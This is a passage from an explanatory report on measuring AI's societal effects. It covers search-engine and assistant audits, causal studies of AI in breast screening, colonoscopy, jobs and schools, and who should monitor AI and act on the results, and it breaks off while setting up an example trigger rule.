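A researcher could use this route to request the results of experiments in which Google changed its ranking or hid a summary from some users. The results could cover far more people than the 770 in Agarwal and Sen's main comparison, and longer periods. Researchers would still depend on the company's description of what it tested, as they do with the usage data that AI companies choose to publish.

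The Act's early results were modest. Companies published the first risk assessments and audit reports in November 2024. Civil-society groups that reviewed the assessments complained that they described safety measures at length but gave little data on whether those measures worked. The audits have a similar limitation, because a company can follow every required procedure and still harm society.

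Enforcement has concentrated on social media. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome for researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing such access. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. These cases matter to search engine auditors because they concern the same right of access, but none tested how it applies to a ranking.

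### What court cases revealed

Courts can compel companies to hand over documents and employees to testify. In the US government's monopoly case against Google, which went to trial in 2023, a Google executive described Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of users' clicks to help rank results. Hannak and colleagues had made their fake accounts click on results and found no effect on what those accounts saw. The two findings are compatible because pooled clicks can change the list for everybody, including the control account, and comparing accounts can't detect a change they all share.

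Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His opinion cites a 2020 internal study in which Google found it could significantly reduce the quality of its search engine without losing search revenue. An outside auditor might have noticed a decline in quality, but could not have learned that Google had studied how such a decline would affect its revenue.

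A European case shows how outside and inside evidence can support each other. In 2017 the European Commission found that Google had favoured its own shopping comparison service in its search results. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page. Outside auditors could have recorded those positions by running enough searches, but they would have needed inside information to establish that Google exempted its own service from certain rules that could demote rivals.

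Litigation is too slow and narrow to replace regular audits. The European Commission opened its Google Shopping case in 2010, and the EU's highest court did not uphold the decision against Google until September 2024. In the American case, a judge ordered Google in September 2025 to share some search data with qualified competitors, but gave researchers no equivalent right. Both cases were about competition, so the lawyers had little reason to ask how ranking affects what people know.

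### An audit plan for a built-in assistant

An AI assistant in a phone or office program may summarise messages, suggest replies and recommend products. Suppose an auditor worries that it steers people towards its maker's own services, and does so more with some users than with others. The auditor could combine the methods used on search engines:

1. **State the claim and what would count against it.** The auditor might predict that the assistant recommends its maker's calendar or cloud storage more often than an equally good rival. Equal rates would count against the worry.

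2. **Collect realistic tasks.** Volunteers can supply requests they have actually made, with private details removed, in every language the audit covers. The auditor should keep some tasks secret, so that the company can't adjust the assistant to pass the test.

3. **Run matched accounts.** The accounts should differ only in one feature, such as the user's age, and one of them needs an exact duplicate. Suppose the duplicates get different recommendations for 20% of tasks, while accounts with different ages disagree on 26%. Detecting that six-point difference at two standard errors takes about 390 tasks for each comparison, if the tasks are independent.

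4. **Look for a bias that all accounts share.** The auditor can give the assistant descriptions of two products, then swap the brand names and ask again. If it recommends the maker's brand both times, it is responding to the name rather than the description. Human judges who don't know which brand is which can check whether the descriptions are equally good.

5. **Record what people see and do.** A browser extension can't usually observe an assistant that is part of a phone's operating system. Volunteers could instead save a screenshot when prompted at random times. Messages often contain other people's secrets, so the auditor should keep only the suggestion, the type of task and whether the volunteer accepted it.

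6. **Remove the feature at random.** An employer could switch off recommendations for some teams and compare the products that each team uses six months later. It should choose whole teams, because colleagues copy each other's habits. The auditor should ask people whether they are satisfied, but not treat satisfaction as evidence that the assistant has no effect.

7. **Repeat the tests and save the answers.** The auditor should rerun the same tasks on fixed dates and after every announced change of model, and store each answer with its date and version.

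The first four steps need little more than accounts and time, though a company's terms of use may forbid automated testing. Switching a feature off usually needs the cooperation of whoever administers the software. The Digital Services Act may not help with an assistant inside a word processor, because the Act's yearly assessments and Article 40 apply only to designated platforms and search engines. Before signing a contract, a government department or large employer can ask for access to records and the ability to switch features off. Someone who buys a single phone lacks that bargaining power, so auditors will probably learn about office assistants sooner than about the ones people use at home.

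## Working out whether AI caused a change

An auditor who can switch a feature off for some teams and leave it on for others can find out what that feature does. Usually nobody can do this, because people and firms have already adopted AI for their own reasons. Researchers then have to compare people who have more exposure to AI with people who have less, which gets harder as AI spreads.

### When almost everyone is exposed

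Suppose that 25% of adults would feel lonely in a given month without AI, and that using AI raises this to 27%. A researcher surveys a random sample and compares users with non-users. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% *power*), and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't (5% *significance*). The number of people she needs is roughly

*N* = 7.85 × *p*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *f*) × *d*²]

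Here *p* is how common the outcome is (0.25), *d* is the difference she hopes to detect (0.02), and *f* is the share of people who use AI. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 standard errors corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power.

| Share exposed to AI | People needed | Unexposed people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,700 | 7,400 |
| 80% | 23,000 | 4,600 |
| 95% | 77,500 | 3,900 |
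| 99% | 372,000 | 3,700 |

At 100% the formula divides by zero, and no sample is large enough.

The last column shows a partial remedy. With a list of non-users, the researcher could recruit 7,400 of them and the same number of users, bringing the total back to about 14,700. Good records can therefore solve the sample-size problem, as long as enough non-users exist.

But the last 5% are unusual. They may be very old or ill, have no reliable internet connection, or object to AI on principle. Suppose that 30% of them would be lonely whether or not they used AI. The researcher would find loneliness among 27% of users and 30% of non-users, and conclude that AI reduces loneliness by three percentage points when it had raised it by two. A larger survey would not correct this error. She could compare non-users with users of the same age, health and income, but that corrects only for recorded differences.

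Hidden AI use increases the required sample size further. In the earlier example of firms with AI inside their software, it shrank the measured difference by two-fifths. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the same error here would mean surveying almost three times as many people.

### Randomising before the rollout

The surest way to avoid unusual comparison groups is to form the groups at random before the technology spreads. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and helped them spot suspicious areas. Random assignment of so many women made the two groups almost certain to be alike on average, even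 in ways nobody had measured.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many women developed *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than usual. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed fairly narrowly.

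The trial didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 1.2 million women. The evidence on detection is stronger. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) counts this benefit as demonstrated in the setting studied, but notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

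The trial randomly chose which women's scans went through the software, but not which radiologists used it. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, and using AI made them less careful when reading without it, the usual procedure would have looked worse than it was. A trial of this kind can't detect that change because the change would affect the comparison group too.

Trials are also slow. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the results on interval cancer appeared in January 2026. Denton and colleagues similarly complain that evidence on chatbots' long-term effects usually arrives too late to influence how developers build a model. A five-year trial of a chatbot would mostly produce evidence about models that were no longer in use.

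### Before and after, with no control group

When a clinic or firm has already introduced AI for everyone, researchers often compare its results from before and after the change. The best-known example of loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of performance.

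In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

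Other things besides the use of AI changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, but the clinics had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations, so the mix of patients could have changed in ways the adjustment missed.

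In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Doctors can correct a habit much faster than they can relearn a skill.

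On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was higher than the 22.4% on days without it, but lower than the 28.4% from before the clinics had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may also have done worse without it in randomised trials of the software, which would make its benefit look larger than it is. But a simpler explanation for these numbers is that patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

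Data from clinics that had no AI but were affected by the suspension could have helped researchers decide between these explanations. They would subtract the change in those clinics from the change in the clinics with AI, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If detection in clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 25%, about half of the six-point fall would have had some other cause. The method assumes that both sets of clinics would have changed by the same amount if none had introduced AI.

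A later study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
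|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who expect help tomorrow may look less carefully today, then recover once the help has gone. But the Norwegian study could have missed a modest loss. The less experienced doctors' examinations before and after AI were on average 17 months apart, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some decline. The study was also rather small. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 examinations in each phase. Pedersen and colleagues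 planned for 688, and the less experienced doctors completed only 476 after giving up AI.

Sánchez calls the Polish result a "signal", which seems right for a result that comes from one study and has so many other possible causes. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Half of the doctors, chosen by lottery, would have AI for some months and then work without it, while the other half would do the reverse. A suspended screening programme would then affect both halves at the same time.

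### Two studies of jobs

Payroll and tax records cover far more people than a trial can, and they exist whether or not anyone planned a study. Two teams have used such records to look for effects of AI on jobs, with results that seem to conflict:

| | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* |
|---|---|---|
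| Country and latest data | United States, June 2026 | Denmark, December 2024 |
| People covered | 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that use the payroll company ADP | 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces |
| Measure of exposure | How much of an occupation's work AI could do | Whether workers use chatbots and employers encourage it |
| Main finding | Employment of people aged 22–25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations | Chatbots have not changed average earnings or hours by more than 2% |

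The American figure of 19% comes from comparing two trends among people aged 22–25. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, their number fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more young people leaving. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

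The 19% shortfall measures young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones, so it isn't a count of lost jobs. Suppose that each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten move from exposed occupations to unexposed ones. The exposed occupations then have 90 and the others 110, a shortfall of 18%, although everybody still has a job. Something like this may have happened in the American data, since the total number of people aged 22–25 fell by only about 2%. The move would still be a loss for a graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop.

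Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The shortfall widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so high borrowing costs probably don't explain the recent widening. The shortfall is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. But the two kinds of occupation had already followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the shortfall is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys.

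The gap also shrinks when the researchers adjust for the level of education in each occupation, much as the gap in Boston mortgage refusals shrank once researchers added credit histories. But the smaller gap is harder to interpret here. If AI is best at knowledge people learn from books, it will mainly threaten occupations that employ graduates. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect along with differences unrelated to AI.

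Humlum and Vestergaard could test the explanation more directly because they knew which workplaces had adopted chatbots. They found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced their young staff any more than other workplaces. This suggests that something other than AI caused the decline.

There are other possibilities, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention several reasons why comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead:

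- **Adoption isn't random.** A growing firm may have both the money to introduce AI and a need for more staff, which would hide any jobs that AI replaced.
- **Researchers measure adoption badly.** In Danish workplaces that offered no encouragement, chatbot or training, about 40% of workers had still used chatbots at work, and 7% used them daily.
- **Firms anticipate.** A firm that has not introduced AI may stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them.
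- **Firms affect each other.** If a firm with AI takes customers from a rival without it, the rival may be the one that cuts jobs. The comparison would then make AI look good for employment.

The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots hadn't changed their users' average pay or hours much by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about young people looking for their first job, who may suffer if all firms become more cautious about hiring at once. The Danish records also stop seven months before the July 2025 data in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues first found a gap. Two years without an effect on pay doesn't rule out a later one, since electricity took decades to make factories more productive.

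Averages can also hide early changes. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but there were too few of them to affect the average. They may also have been ambitious people who would have changed occupation anyway. Extending the Danish records to 2026 and applying both measures of exposure to the same workers could help resolve the larger disagreement.

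### When access suddenly disappears

People choose whether to start using AI, which causes problems when comparing users with non-users. Studying a sudden loss of access, such as a government block or a server failure, avoids some of these problems because users don't choose when it happens.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it on 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose, so at least some people had regained access.

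The result changed when the researchers collected more data. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered more than 36,000 programmers and found that losing ChatGPT briefly led less experienced programmers to produce more and better work, but made experienced ones less productive at routine tasks. The first estimate could have been reported as showing that ChatGPT doubles programmers' output, a claim the later results don't support. The matter remains unsettled because the data covered only four weeks in one country, where the ban was easy to get around.

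Outages are shorter but more frequent. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. This is reasonable evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. Researchers should check what caused each outage, because outages caused by heavy demand tend to happen at unusually busy times. Outages of a single chatbot are also becoming less informative, because users can switch to another one.

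A sudden loss of AI shows how far people depend on it, but not what they would be like if they had never had it. A translator who has used AI for three years may have stopped using her old dictionaries and accepted tighter deadlines, so she will lose more time in an afternoon without AI than it ever saved her in an afternoon. A few hours is also far too short for a lost skill or a neglected friendship to recover.

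### School bans as a comparison

Researchers may soon be able to study longer and more deliberate bans. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

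A Stanford review in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in schools, about 3%, could test cause and effect, as Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students in those studies generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

Researchers could compare how pupils' unaided writing changes in Los Angeles and in similar Californian districts without a ban. In New York they could also compare the last year of middle school, which the ban covers, with the first year of high school, which it doesn't. They should start soon, because they need to measure how well pupils write before the bans have much effect.

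Use at home is likely to be the biggest problem. A school can ban chatbots in class, but most of its pupils can still open one on a phone, and some will come across AI in search results without looking for it. Suppose a ban lowers the share of pupils who use AI for schoolwork from 60% to 45%. If using AI changes a pupil's chance of some outcome by two percentage points, the ban will change the district's average by only 0.3 points (15% of two). If a quarter of pupils have the outcome, as in the loneliness example, detecting a 0.3-point change would take about 650,000 pupils, compared with 14,700 for a two-point change.

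Researchers can correct for partial compliance by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in use, in this case 0.3 by 0.15. This requires an accurate measure of use, which is hard to get from pupils once AI is banned. It also assumes that the ban affects pupils only by reducing their use of AI. If teachers responded to the ban by setting more handwritten essays, the extra practice could improve pupils' writing whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

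Even with enough pupils, there are only two districts. The formula assumes that people's outcomes are independent, but a strike, a new reading curriculum or a restriction on phones affects everyone in a district at once. Testing another 100,000 pupils in Los Angeles would not separate the ban's effect from that of a new curriculum that started in the same term. The two districts may also have acted because AI was already causing more trouble there than elsewhere. Comparisons between school years in New York avoid some of these problems, but the move to high school changes much else in a pupil's life.

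Researchers will have a much better comparison if many other districts introduce bans at different times. But if nearly all do so at once, the comparison group will disappear again, this time because hardly any school allows AI.

### Effects on people who don't use AI

Comparing users with non-users is also misleading when AI affects the non-users, as navigation apps affected drivers who didn't use them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Denmark, even workers who had never used a chatbot had taken on new tasks because of AI. Such tasks can include checking what AI has written or writing rules for its use. Most surveys count an employee who corrects a colleague's AI-written report as a non-user.

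Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be badly misleading when the two groups compete. Suppose that 200 people apply for jobs and employers will interview 20 of them. Without AI, each half of the applicants would get ten interviews. Now one half uses AI to improve its applications and gets 13, leaving seven for the other half. A researcher who compared the groups would find that AI almost doubles a person's chance of an interview, but AI only shifted three interviews from non-users to users, and the total stayed at 20. If the other half then catches up by using AI too, each half will get ten interviews again, with the added cost of the software.

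Researchers can measure spillover effects by assigning whole places instead of individuals, and varying the share of people exposed in each place. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues randomly varied the share of eligible young people in each area who were offered help from a French job-search programme. Participants found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of other young people in the same area, and the net benefit was very small. Comparing only participants with their neighbours would have made the programme look like a success.

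A similar trial could offer an AI tool for job applications to no jobseekers in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. Researchers could then compare jobseekers without the tool in the half-and-half towns with jobseekers in the towns that had none. Any difference would show how other people's use of AI affects those who don't use it. But because the trial compares towns rather than individuals, one with 20 towns may have low statistical power even if thousands of people take part.

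Some effects are too widespread to measure even by comparing towns in a trial. If AI changes what publishers put online or what national employers expect from a graduate, those changes will affect every town in the trial. Researchers would then have to rely on baselines and on comparisons between countries, which are much weaker evidence.

### Keeping some places or periods free of AI

As natural comparison groups disappear, institutions can preserve some on purpose. A health service could leave a few clinics without a particular AI tool for several years, or a benefits agency could have staff handle every tenth week's claims without it. Choosing the clinics or weeks by lottery avoids relying on the last non-users, who are unusual people. Holding back 5% of cases rather than 1% also cuts the total sample needed in the loneliness example from 372,000 to 77,500.

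Researchers can learn different things from AI-free periods and AI-free places. The Polish clinics are a good model for AI-free periods, because when equipment turns itself off on set dates, nobody chooses which patients go without AI. Regular AI-free days would let a hospital track how its doctors perform unaided. But doctors who use AI for the rest of the week may keep habits they formed while using it, so researchers can't tell from AI-free days how well those doctors would have done if the hospital had never bought the software. To find that out, they need places where staff work without AI the whole time.

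Such places can't be entirely free of AI, since staff and patients will have it on their phones. The aim should be to withhold one tool for one purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to record what people use instead.

The ethical objection to withholding AI is that it may deny people something that would help them. In breast screening, for example, the Swedish trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to Sánchez. At those rates, screening 10,000 women without AI would find about 14 fewer cancers. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, but few people would accept that risk to give researchers a comparison group.

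The objection is much weaker when nobody knows whether a tool helps. Before the Swedish trial, it wasn't clear which group of women would be better off. Sánchez notes that medical trials are usually large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms, so a lack of evidence of harm is limited reassurance. If AI also harms people slowly, the people researchers left without it would be better off. Exposing everyone to AI at once is also an experiment, but it has no control group, and usually nobody asks people's permission.

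This reply doesn't justify holding back a treatment after a trial has shown that it works. Once there is good evidence of a benefit, researchers should look for ways to measure the harms without putting patients at risk. To check whether radiologists are losing their skill, for example, a hospital could test them without AI on old scans for which it already knows which women had cancer. The radiologists may concentrate harder than usual because they know it is a test, so the results would show what they can do rather than what they normally do.

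When a tool's value is still uncertain, giving it to some sites later is easier to defend than never giving it to them. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every site eventually gets the technology, in an order decided by lottery. Sánchez describes one such trial at four American stroke centres, in which software that detects blocked arteries in the brain shortened the wait for treatment by about 11 minutes. Many organisations already introduce software in stages because they can't train everybody at once, so choosing the order by lottery adds little delay.

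A council with 20 housing offices could give an AI assistant to ten of them, chosen by lottery, next spring and to the others a year later. Both groups should include offices in rich and poor areas. The council should tell tenants which system their office uses and decide beforehand which results would end the wait early. After a year, it would know whether the assistant had changed how long cases took or how often tenants appealed, provided the effect was large enough to show up in 20 offices. It would learn little about whether staff lose their judgment over five or ten years. Finding that out would require some offices to wait much longer, which would be harder to justify if the first year showed that tenants were better off with the assistant.

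## Deciding who monitors and what makes them act

If the council's trial shows that its AI assistant makes tenants wait longer, the council can switch the assistant off. The council also keeps the case records, can order staff to complete them, and runs the housing offices. Few organisations have all of these powers over an effect of AI. An AI company may hold the records and a regulator may have a legal right to some of them, while nobody has a duty to respond to the results.

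Published plans for monitoring AI mostly cover how to collect data. They cover in less detail who could compel a company to supply that data, and in the least detail who must act on it.

### Plans for collecting the data

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI themselves. As an example to follow, they cited a 2019 test of more than a hundred commercial face recognition systems by NIST, the American standards institute. It found that the systems worked significantly better for some groups of people than for others. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously, track which industries were adopting AI and record cases of harm.

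They did not ask for any power to compel companies. Governments would analyse products already on sale, without privileged access to companies' internal information. This works for face recognition, because a customer can test it on a set of photographs. It works much less well for finding out what people use chatbots for, because the companies hold most of those records.

Whittlestone and Clark thought a plan like theirs could fail if a government set up a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions. They therefore recommended starting with small projects that meet a need some part of government has already identified.

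Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments obtain company data. They want to link information on which businesses build a model into their products, what people do with those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Different organisations hold different parts of this information. A company that hosts a model knows how much each customer uses it, an app's developer knows what its users ask for, and outsiders can often observe the consequences best.

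Suppose applicants with foreign names start getting fewer interviews in one city. This could have many causes. If usage records showed that most large employers there had recently adopted the same model for screening CVs, investigators would have a specific explanation to test.

Stein and colleagues take their models from medicine and transport. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations of individual patients with population-wide monitoring, and it can require a new warning label or, in extreme cases, remove a drug from sale. In hospitals, incident reporting works best when reports lead to standard corrective actions. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

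The drug regulator is the better model for slow effects, because a safety board has little to investigate until something crashes. Drugs are still easier to monitor than AI, because a patient usually knows which drug she took and her doctor recorded the dose, while an applicant may not know that software ranked her.

Governments can ask companies for data or require it. Asking is quicker and more flexible, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Stein and colleagues give the example of Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office order businesses to answer its surveys. They list figures that governments could request first, including AI use by industry and region, and how many minutes a month a model is unavailable. Some requests would create bad incentives. For example, a company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it.

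*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) examined what developers of large general-purpose models were already disclosing. It was written for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The report covered four practices: sharing information on use, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and violations of usage rules, and sharing user feedback. Companies collected some of this information but generally did not share it.

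Pratt and Tanjaya found several obstacles to documenting and sharing AI's effects. Without agreed standards, each organisation can claim that documenting effects is somebody else's job. Privacy rules and contracts restrict what companies can pass on, and disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. There is also little infrastructure for combining reports, and developers of open models often can't see who uses their models.

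As a remedy, they propose a national monitoring function with target dates. Governments were to commit resources by September 2025 and have plans for monitoring incidents by March 2026. By March 2027 they should also be monitoring the use of models above an agreed level of risk or capability. These targets would produce information but would not require governments to act on it.

### What exists in late 2026

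In May, Anthropic (2026) published the research questions of The Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects using information from inside the company. Several concern slow or diffuse effects. One is how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior work they used to learn from. Another is what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models. The Institute also asks whether companies and governments could adjust how fast AI spreads through each industry, much as central banks adjust interest rates.

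Anthropic promises more detailed and more frequent data on jobs and AI use, along with monthly survey results. It expects the Institute to influence what data the company publishes and how it releases its technology. But the agenda doesn't name any result that would oblige Anthropic to act.

In 2021, when Clark already worked at Anthropic, he and Whittlestone predicted that if governments failed to measure AI, companies would fund measurement that suited narrow commercial interests. They were partly right, since companies now supply some of the most detailed data on AI use. The Institute's questions are much broader than they predicted, though Anthropic still decides which answers to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers to give researchers better evidence.

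Governments also have AI institutes. By 2024, the British and American ones had voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models before release, and Stein and colleagues suggested extending the agreements to cover data collected after release. Testing a model before release may reveal that it could help someone build a weapon, but it can't show how ten years of using AI affects radiologists' skills.

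In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, lists areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. The panel does not know whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or what shape the effects on jobs will take. It also knows little about how people's individual interactions with AI lead to changes in civic participation or social cohesion. On these, existing studies provide "snapshots" but "not the cumulative trajectory", which is what someone monitoring slow effects most needs.

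The panel also counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. The panel's role is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, so it can point out a gap but cannot order a company to fill it. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding duty. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems perform after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems start later. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws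 cover. Articles 72 and 73 will have little practical effect until those rules start. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

Even when fully in force, these duties will mostly produce system monitoring. A serious incident is an event such as a death, major property damage or a breach of fundamental rights, so a slow decline in people's skills would not count. A provider could show every year that its hiring software worked as intended while the software made it harder for a generation to find first jobs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the Act relies largely on reports made before a product goes on sale, and that periodic reports can often satisfy the duties that apply afterwards. Authorities may therefore receive accurate reports that omit the most important consequences.

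| | Who collects the data | Who can compel it | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark's plan | Government teams, with outside help | Nobody | Nobody in particular |
| Stein and colleagues' plan | Governments, companies and researchers | Governments, where they pass a law | Governments, in ways still to be decided |
| Pratt and Tanjaya's plan | Companies and national monitoring bodies | Governments, where companies' incentives fail | Nobody in particular |
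| The Anthropic Institute | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company | Nobody; Anthropic's leaders may |
| Government AI institutes | The institutes, through tests | Nobody, where testing is voluntary | Nobody, where agreements are voluntary |
| UN scientific panel | Researchers whose work it reviews | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply high-risk systems | National authorities | Suppliers and authorities, after a serious incident |

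The last column can also be used to check new laws, including the AI bills before the US Congress. A bill that requires tests before release and lets an agency block dangerous models covers capabilities. To cover societal effects, it would also have to require measurements of people or institutions after release and name an agency that must act on the results.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have a reasonable excuse for leaving the last column empty, because they don't yet know which effects will be serious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may choose measures that don't work or that do harm, and these can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

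The Collingridge dilemma is that people can control a technology only before they understand it. With AI, the remedy can also become hard to reverse. School districts that ban chatbots, for example, are acting on very little evidence about cause and effect. If the bans turn out to hold pupils back, the districts may already have rewritten their courses and exams to fit them.

Waiting is especially tempting when an effect is slow, because each year's delay seems to do little harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI. It still covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices, but not bias or privacy, which the 2025 edition included.

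A *trigger* is a result, fixed in advance, that requires a named body to investigate or act. It addresses part of the dilemma because people agree on what evidence would be enough before they have it, so they don't have to choose between a ban today and an argument in ten years about whether the figures are bad enough.

Liu divides the delay in governing robots into three parts: the time before an effect becomes visible, the time institutions take to respond to a verified signal, and the time before help reaches the people affected. A trigger mainly shortens the second part. Liu would count an action as a response only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, releases money or delivers practical help. Public statements and preliminary consultations would not count. This is a good rule for anyone drafting a trigger.

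A trigger won't work for effects that nobody thought to measure. It also protects poorly against sudden and irreversible harm, because the first bad reading might come after the harm is done.

### Writing a trigger

Many AI laws already contain numbers, but most of these determine who must comply rather than act as triggers, which determine when someone must respond. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value to decide which companies face closer scrutiny. One example is a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations used to train a model.

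Triggers that require action exist for individual systems. In one scenario in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), software blocks a model's release if a measure of unfairness to one language group exceeds a set limit. A named reviewer can approve the release only after the model passes a new test. A similar rule for a societal effect needs more detail because several organisations have to cooperate.

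Suppose a country has introduced breast-screening software like that in the Swedish trial, and health officials worry that radiologists will get worse at reading scans without it. They could agree on the following terms:

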